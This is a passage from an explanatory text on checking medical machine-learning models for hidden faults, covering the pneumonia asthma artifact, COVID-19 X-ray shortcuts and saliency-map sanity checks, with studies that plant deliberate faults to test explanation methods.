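The additive model with pairs beat two black boxes, and its lead over logistic regression was roughly as large as the old neural network's. This fits Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate. Much of the gain came from letting the curves take any shape. When the team gave the model the age bands and other ranges that doctors drew up for logistic regression, its AUC fell by about 0.01. These are small differences on one data set, and not everyone expects them to hold elsewhere. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (2026), a study of deaths in Ontario, describes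 the current version of these models, called explainable boosting machines, as methods that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability".

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). The model's graph for asthma clearly showed the pattern, with a history of asthma lowering the predicted odds of death by 20%.

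Even an effect this small could decide who went home, because the project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients rated low-risk to die. A hypothetical patient whose other findings give a 1.2% risk of death has odds of 0.012/0.988, or 0.0121. Multiplying by 0.8 for asthma lowers the odds to 0.0097 and the risk to 0.96%. A hospital that treated everyone below 1% at home would send this patient home only if they had asthma.

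An editor can remove the asthma term, which gives both patients a forecast of about 1.2%. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the forecasts overall. But doctors would expect the asthma patient's risk at home to be higher than 1.2%, and the records contain no patients from whom to estimate it. The editor can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the forecast, but has to use medical knowledge to decide by how much.

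### Editing the age curve

Age was among the most important inputs. Its curve is flat at −0.27 points for patients under 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. The baseline is about −2.1, so an 86-year-old who is average in every other way has a total of −1.75. This corresponds to a risk of death of $1/(1+e^{1.75})$, or 15%. The same calculation gives 11% at age 70 and 8.5% at age 40.

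The curve looked suspicious where risk jumped at around age 86 and where it dropped after 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably an accident of having so few very old patients. The jump was harder to explain. It might have been an artifact, or doctors might have treated people over 85 differently.

Wang and colleagues built a program called GAM Changer that lets people edit such curves on screen, and worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They drew a straight line from age 81 to 87, because the sudden rise in risk at the end of that range could have made slightly younger patients look too low-risk to admit. They then raised the curve for the oldest patients to the level of those slightly younger. This second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, and most of the 28 were women. It changed two correct forecasts of survival to forecasts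 of death and reduced accuracy by 0.0004.

The loss is this small mostly because few patients are that old, and it can't show that the edit was right. The program measures accuracy on the hospital records that contain the suspected fault, so an edit that makes the model safer may well lower its measured accuracy.

### What the reader has to know

Somebody has to recognise that a pattern is wrong. Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the forecast risk in the same model, which the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the model. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at 18% for lung disease and more than 30% for chest pain, a larger effect than that of asthma. Asthma probably attracted attention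 first because a lower risk for people with a lung disease is obviously odd.

The inputs also need a clear meaning. The heart rate curve puzzled the team until they found that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. The database used zero for both normal and unmeasured rates, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor can work out what a heart rate of zero means in this data, but not what a single pixel of an X-ray means.

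A model with more inputs is also harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with nearly 4,000 inputs, to forecast which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They couldn't go through all its terms in the paper, so they showed the six largest for each of three patients. Those terms explain the three forecasts, but a term like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among the thousands of others.

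Some edits depend on values as well as facts. In a model of sepsis in children, the physician on Wang's team removed small dips in risk at high temperatures, because a child whose temperature fell within one might miss treatment. The team accepted more false alarms as a result. They say they might edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there. A data scientist who tried the program worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program keeps a history of edits and shows which groups they affect, which makes bad edits easier to trace but doesn't prevent them.

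### Equally accurate models with different curves

An additive model's curves are faithful to the model, which adds them up to compute its forecast, but they may still describe the patients poorly. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models on ten data sets with several algorithms. The best models were about equally accurate but had different curves. On records of reoffending, one model showed no effect of race and another showed a strong effect. A model that favours a few strong inputs can hide the effect of race in a correlated input, such as postcode.

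Their intensive-care example is closer to the pneumonia case. One input measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Hospitals seldom measured it in healthier patients, so whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Models built from trees showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which revealed the problem. A model built from smooth curves couldn't bend that sharply, so the fault didn't show, and the model underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, recommend tree-based models. A hospital could also fit several kinds of model and investigate where their results differ.

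Correlated inputs make repairs harder as well. Deleting the asthma term from a finished model doesn't change the other curves. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is riskier, because the new model can recover the effect from other inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows this with simulated data in which sex and working hours were closely correlated. Retraining the model without sex as an input didn't change its predictions.

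Even deleting the asthma term from the trained model may fix only part of the problem. A patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still get the 18% reduction in odds for the lung disease. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding an input closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. This could work if the new input captured the extra care these patients received, but hospitals would have to record that care.

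### Searching for the same fault elsewhere

Lengerich and colleagues have since partly automated the search. They fit an additive model and run two tests on its curves. The first checks whether a sudden jump in risk fits the data better than a straight line drawn across it. The second looks for places where risk stops rising and begins to fall. It ignores dips, because risk usually dips across the healthy range of a blood test.

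They applied the tests to three sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, spanning three decades. In all three sets, patients with extremely high blood sodium had a lower risk of death than those with moderately high sodium. The newest set showed the same pattern for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Risk was highest at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell steeply above that, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. A model trained on these records would rate some of the patients with the worst kidney function as safer than patients with milder damage, and a hospital that relied on it might withhold the treatment that had kept the sicker patients alive.

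Lengerich and colleagues also take the curve to suggest that more patients with moderate creatinine levels might benefit from dialysis. This is less certain, because very high levels may also be found in people with long-standing kidney failure, who could differ in other ways from people whose kidneys have just begun to fail. The team say that only studies following new patients can show what causes these patterns.

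Their tests need an input measured on a scale. Asthma is recorded as yes or no, so its term has no peak for the tests to find, and someone who knows the disease still has to notice that the model wrongly treats asthma as protective.

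## COVID-19 X-ray models that read the wrong parts of the image

In 2020, research teams around the world trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and many reported excellent results. But models built in the usual way had a fault that, unlike the asthma rule, became obvious when someone tested them on another hospital's patients. That test couldn't show what the models had learned instead of the disease, so a team at the University of Washington used explanations to find out.

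### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already found a similar fault in pneumonia models. They used X-rays from Mount Sinai and from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could score well by recognising the hospital. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

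An image model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of images from both hospitals. Its AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, where recognising the hospital couldn't help. It was 0.815 in Indiana, which had supplied no training data. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps suggested that it relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. But covering the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

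The most convincing evidence came from an experiment without heat maps. Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

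As the gap between the hospitals widened, the model looked better on new patients from those hospitals but did worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the differences between the columns in the lower two rows are too large to be due to chance.

Rudin's account of a model that picked up the word "portable" goes a little further than the paper by Zech and colleagues, who suggest only that a pneumonia model could learn to treat portable scans as a sign of disease. But they found that a network could always tell portable scans from Mount Sinai's wards from those from its emergency department. They learned why by looking through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

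### Positive images from one source, negative from another

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021, that the usual training data for COVID-19 models made this problem about as bad as it could be. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that researchers tended to publish directions for building their models instead of the models themselves. The team therefore built and audited hundreds of their own, based on a design typical of dozens of studies.

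Their first dataset used 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays that Zech and colleagues had also used. Those X-rays dated from 1992 to 2015, before the disease existed, though the patients may have had other illnesses.

Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering or the cropping, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. A model that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1 on new images from the same sources without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

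The second dataset was better matched because its positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources. On images from the other dataset, their AUC fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset they were trained on. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

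A drop like this can have causes other than a model reading the wrong parts of the image. The X-rays in scientific papers probably show unusually clear cases, whereas a patient in Valencia counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. The drop remained when the team relabelled the Valencia images so that only patients with visible signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and simpler models did no better.

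### Saliency maps and generated X-rays

To find out what the models were using, the team first made saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the patient's X-ray, $x'$ is a COVID-negative X-ray from the training data, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of each goes into a blended image. The fraction measures how much the model's output $f$ would change if pixel $i$ of the blended image became slightly brighter. The method multiplies this by the difference between the two X-rays at that pixel, then averages over many negative X-rays and blends. Like SHAP, it explains how a patient differs from a background, here people without COVID-19.

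Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or arrows that authors had drawn on the published images. Others highlighted the edges of the picture, the outline of the heart or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. On one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

For the second method, the team trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse, while two more networks tried to tell the altered X-rays from real ones. To discourage unnecessary changes, training also penalised the generators if an X-ray passed through both didn't return to its original form. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

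The team trained these generators on the two sources of X-rays, without using the diagnostic models, so the changes show how the sources differ. The diagnostic models usually put the altered X-rays in the opposite class. Some of the changes must have affected the models' classifications, but these could have been changes to the lungs, the markers or both.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited single features by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers. This raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the log odds for the positive image by 5.63, which divides the odds by almost 280. The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. Moving a negative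 patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These experiments show that the model used the markers and the shoulders in those X-rays, but not how much of its overall AUC came from them.

### What the explanations added

The external test was already reason enough to keep these models out of hospitals. The explanations suggested what was wrong, and the edited X-rays confirmed it. Developers need to know the cause to fix the problem. A developer who sees only a lower AUC might try a different kind of network, which made little difference here.

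The team could have found some of the causes without explaining any model. When they averaged the X-rays in each of the four collections, the differences in markers and borders were visible. An average can't show which differences a model uses, but a developer can test any suspicious feature by editing it and rerunning the model. So for these shortcuts, the saliency maps helped mainly by reducing the number of features to test.

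The maps were more valuable for finding shortcuts that also work at other hospitals. They highlighted patient positioning, and the averaged X-rays showed that positioning differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets. A model that relies on positioning therefore keeps some of its accuracy on the other dataset, which looks like success in external validation. The team also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals they hadn't been trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use sex as a shortcut that works in both.

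The external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore still overstate how well the models detect disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the models' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts.

They also conclude that explanations should be required before such models are used on patients. Their results support a thorough audit before release, by people who can alter X-rays and rerun the model.

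It is unclear whether the fault ever affected patients. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one published model, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Better-matched images did not cure the problem

The team had expected the Valencia images to offer fewer shortcuts, yet models trained on them also did badly elsewhere. The positive and negative images were only partly matched, because the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. A model could therefore still learn to tell the collections apart. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases.

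Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they build a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes test models for specific image properties, such as sharpness or contrast. If a test model can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same property. These tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. The tests can miss shortcuts that nobody thought to test for, such as shoulder position.

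Using images from a single institution may not be enough to make a model's performance consistent. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The second set covered almost an extra year of the pandemic. A shortcut, changes in the patients or changes in the disease might explain the difference, and the two AUCs are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

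### Dermatologists describe what changed

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee later joined dermatologists to audit five models, including two consumer smartphone apps, that tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, argue that saliency maps suit this task poorly because they can't separate a mole's colour from its texture or pinpoint a tint that covers the whole photograph.

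The researchers trained a generator for each model to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the model rated benign and one it rated malignant. Unlike the COVID-19 generators, these learned from the diagnostic model's own output, and the training discouraged changes that didn't affect that output. Two dermatologists then separately examined thousands of pairs, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

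The difference the dermatologists noted most often was darker pigment in the mole, which nearly always made the models more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. But the models also responded to the surrounding skin. In images taken with a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, hair on the skin usually went with a benign prediction. A pinker image made one model's prediction more benign and another's more malignant. The team checked the effect of colour by shifting it in 20,260 images, and the predictions moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes implied.

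Accuracy tests had already shown that all five models did poorly on the only one of three test datasets that didn't overlap with their training data, and earlier research had found that skin models were less accurate on darker skin. Neither result could show that a change in lighting or camera settings might alter a diagnosis. The audit also found that darker surrounding skin pushed the models toward predicting cancer, most clearly in a model trained only on light skin. This is a possible cause of the lower accuracy on darker skin, but it is still a hypothesis because the generated images couldn't separate skin tone from dim lighting.

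Judging a model by how reasonable it seems can be misleading. In the audit, the dermatologists' judgments of which image in a pair looked more like cancer most often matched the output of an app called Scanoma, although other models were more accurate.

People can also miss a pattern that medicine has no name for, and a generated change may be open to more than one interpretation. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes a similar method that Lang and colleagues applied to eye photographs and chest X-rays in 2024. The method finds visual features associated with a patient's demographic group or illnesses, but it can't establish what causes them, and social factors can complicate the interpretation.

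### Tissue structure or stain

A more recent audit by Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, was partly reassuring about models that classify tumours from stained slices of tissue. One model looked for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. Its average AUC was 0.73 in repeated tests on the original collection of slides and 0.67 on slides from elsewhere. The slides from elsewhere held frozen tissue, whereas the model had learned from tissue preserved in wax, so the lower AUC didn't necessarily mean that the model relied on a shortcut.

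The method compresses a small square of the slide into 512 numbers and shifts them to raise the model's score for the opposite class. An image generator then redraws the square from the altered numbers. Three pathologists compared the originals with the altered versions. As the model's score for instability rose, the tissue lost its orderly glands and grew in solid sheets, which fits what pathologists already knew about these tumours.

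Many of the images also changed colour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so colour can reveal where a slide came from, much like the tokens on Zech's X-rays. To measure how much colour affected the model's score, the team made two hybrids of each pair, one with the new colour and the old tissue structure, and one with the old colour and the new structure. They then used the Shapley method to divide the change in score between colour and structure.

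Pushing images toward instability raised the log odds by a median of 8.9. Structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and colour for 1.1, and structure contributed more than colour in every patient. The AUCs could not have shown this. The split between structure and colour is approximate because the software that transfers stains between images doesn't separate the two perfectly.

Three other models also scored the altered images as more like the intended class. This support is weaker than it seems because Žigutytė and colleagues had trained those models on the same slides, so the models could have learned the same differences between hospitals. The team has yet to test whether pathologists can review a model more efficiently with generated images than with heat maps.

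## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Other audits have succeeded besides the COVID-19 ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that explanations have repeatedly exposed faults in models that did well on ordinary tests. But these successes can't show how often such audits fail, because nobody can count the faults that every audit missed. Some researchers therefore plant a fault. They might train a model to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, confirm that it does, and then check whether an explanation points to the tag, or whether a person reading the explanation notices it. They can also explain a model without the fault to check for false alarms.

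### Scrambling a network's weights

The crudest planted fault destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used a network that recognised everyday objects to make saliency maps for a photograph of a bird. They then replaced the weights (the numbers learned in training) in the layer nearest the output with random ones and made the maps again. They continued down through the layers, in 17 stages, until the whole network was random. A faithful map should change a great deal along the way.

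Plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most alter the score, did change, and so did Grad-CAM maps. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. The first makes a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and the second multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. Their pictures of the bird hardly changed at any stage, so they couldn't have helped a developer find a fault in what the network had learned.

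Integrated Gradients is closely related to the method used in the COVID-19 audits. Once the top layers were randomized, the positive and negative values in its map no longer matched the original ones. But the outline of the bird was still visible, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the picture, so a person comparing the two maps by eye could easily have missed the difference.

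In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them and had to guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Such maps seem plausible because edges are often in the areas people would expect a model to use.

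*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argued that the results depend on the task. In a photograph of one bird, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The reply used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test. Its failure in 2018 is a reason to test it on each new task, but doesn't prove that it is always unfaithful.

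### Heat maps compared with radiologists' markings

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the scrambling test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They also measured how well eight kinds of saliency map matched the areas experts had marked as diseased. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the map highlights the diseased pixels and few others.

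| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| One average mask, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is a fixed picture of where the disease usually appears, made by averaging the experts' markings on other patients' X-rays. Only XRAI did significantly better than this mask, even though the mask uses neither the model nor the patient's own X-ray. A map can therefore overlap the disease fairly well just because pneumonia tends to appear in the same places.

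XRAI also failed the scrambling test on both diseases. Its maps from a fully random network resembled the originals more closely than maps of two different patients usually resemble each other. XRAI builds its map from whole regions of the picture, which may be why so much of the pattern survived. Its maps still located disease better when the network was trained than when it was random, so they depended at least partly on the model. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test, but located collapsed lungs no better than the average mask. Guided Backpropagation passed too, which supports the objection that these results vary with the task.

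A faithful map can also score poorly for localisation. If a network uses a tube as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lung, a map that correctly highlights the tube will get a low score, because much of the tube lies outside the area the experts marked.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on 10 findings. Two radiologists marked the X-rays, and three others marked them separately to show how far experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the first group's markings was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. It did worst on findings that were small, irregular or in several places, as expected given its coarse grid. It overlapped better than the second group did on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material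 fills the lung's air spaces.

The most puzzling result is for devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised these patients from something else in the X-ray, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place. A developer checking a model for shortcuts needs to know which happened, but Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether poor localisation is due to the model or the explanation method.

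*MedicalPatchNet*, published in February 2026, avoids the ambiguity by scoring an X-ray one patch at a time and building the forecast from those scores. Its AUC on the same 10 findings was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network. The map of scores is faithful by design, but it doesn't show what the network responded to within a patch. For example, a patch containing a tube could get a high score for collapsed lung.

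### When explanations disagree

Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for collapsed lung ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. The two networks may have used different evidence, so the differences between the maps aren't necessarily a fault in the maps.

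Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same model's forecast for the same patient, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Both explanations may be correct by their own definitions, as with two SHAP charts that use different background patients. But a doctor might act differently depending on which one they saw.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each alert came with its three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the second method didn't list that sign. For another patient, both methods listed the sign that triggered the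 alarm but ranked it differently.

The clinicians weren't much concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and one senior nurse thought junior staff needed them more. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first but matter less once people have experience with a tool.

This attitude is sensible when an alert is known to be right, as every alert in the exercise was. At the bedside, nobody yet knows whether an alert is right. The interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would help a clinician notice a false alarm sooner, or whether the clinician would accept the more plausible explanation. The disagreement also matters more to a developer than to a clinician, because a developer could waste weeks on a fault that appears in only one method's results.

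### What people look at when they judge a model

An earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), also found that people pay more attention to a model's answers than to its explanations. The researchers planted four kinds of fault and tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

To plant the shortcut, the team put every bird in the training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, and the attribution maps emphasised the background. The methods were less successful with the other faults. When the team mislabelled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like maps from a correctly trained network. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again failed to reveal scrambled weights.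 When the team gave networks pictures unlike any in their training data, some maps looked normal.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's answers and one kind of attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because its answers were wrong.

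The shortcut model got median ratings of 2 or 3, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers noticed that its maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. The team acknowledges that testers may not have consistently acted on what the maps showed partly because dog breeds are familiar enough for people to check the answers themselves. A doctor can't check a forecast of death this way, so might give the explanation more weight.

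### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In these tests the researchers knew what the fault was and where to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the person using the explanation doesn't know this. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of arthritic knees, and X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to judge bone maturity. In each set they planted one of three shortcuts in the images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a slightly blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group.

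They confirmed that a model had learned the shortcut by adding it to images where it didn't belong:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag} \mid \text{answer was something else without it})$$

They counted a model as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts in every class.

The first type of explanation was feature attribution, for which the team used four kinds of saliency map. An ideal map of the faulty model would highlight only the tag. The table shows how similar the real maps of tagged hands were to that ideal. The team counts similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

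| Method | Faulty model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also highlight it, somewhat less, when the model doesn't. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the clean model's maps were even closer to the ideal than those of the model that relied on the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71. A developer who saw a bright tag could therefore reject a sound model. The COVID-19 team guarded against this by swapping the side markers and rerunning the model.

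The blur was much harder to detect. On the hand X-rays, no method scored above 0.21 for similarity to the ideal map.

To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, the team made explanation maps for images of untagged hands and compared the faulty model's maps with the clean model's. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, so the fault changed those maps little. It was between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods, so their maps did differ. The team still conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal the fault. That seems right, because Arun and colleagues found that two sound networks can also produce different maps, and nothing about an untagged hand would lead a developer to suspect a tag.

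The second family measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses. To test for the tag with a method called TCAV, a developer collects images that contain it and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them from other images. TCAV then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for pre-puberty. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but not the blur. When the developer tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the faulty model's scores were indistinguishable from a clean model's. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

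The third family ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the prediction is for a tagged hand, the faulty model's most influential images are mostly tagged too. This is a useful clue, but the developer has to choose a tagged hand and notice what the other images have in common. The shortcut also raised the share of influential images from the correct class, a common measure of quality, so the faulty models looked more trustworthy.

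The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study, but the researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
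| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and concept scores helped somewhat, lowering the model's rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means the participant was undecided, which wouldn't keep a model out of a hospital. The participants weren't clinicians judging X-rays, and a radiologist might be quicker to distrust a highlighted tag.

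*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. It argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective. But a person reading an explanation may not see the information that a statistical test can extract from it.

### Faults that nobody has thought of

A developer who already suspects the tag can test it without an explanation method, by pasting it onto some images and rerunning the model. Explanations would save the most work when nobody yet suspects a particular shortcut, but they did worst in that situation. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that developers can't realistically list every possible shortcut in medical data, because there are so many sources and hospitals keep inconsistent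 records.

Some unknown faults are easier to find than others, though. Suppose a tag appears on a share $p$ of the images and a developer reads $n$ saliency maps chosen at random. The chance that none of the images has the tag is $(1-p)^n$. With 50 maps, that is about 60% if the tag is on 1% of the images, but almost zero if it is on 20%. This helps to explain why saliency maps worked in the COVID-19 audits. Side markers are common on X-rays, and anyone can see that a letter isn't part of a lung. A developer may never come across a rare tag, and may not recognize a faint blur as a fault even when a map highlights it.

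Several newer methods reduce how much people have to inspect by eye. *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays to test for shortcuts, partly because experts would otherwise have to review large sets of saliency maps by hand. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares attribution maps to locate shortcuts, including ones that people can't see. The same team had earlier compared maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race, and found that models reading brain scans were using sex and race as shortcuts. Comparing maps would suit a fault like the blur better than inspection by eye, but the developer has to name the attribute and have a record of it for each patient. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which separates several shortcuts in one model and shows where each appears, also starts from known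 attributes.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) describes a method that comes closer to searching for faults that nobody has listed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, the method marks the patches of several chest X-rays where that feature is most active. A language model that can read images then scores the marked structure from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (an obvious shortcut, such as a chest drain).

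The instructions list familiar faults but let anything outside the collapsed lung count as one, so a developer doesn't have to guess the fault first. The language model still has to recognise what it is shown, and a blur across the whole background would be harder to identify from marked patches than a tube. Planting such a blur in the training images would show whether the procedure can catch it.

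## Racial bias in forecasts of medical need and reoffending

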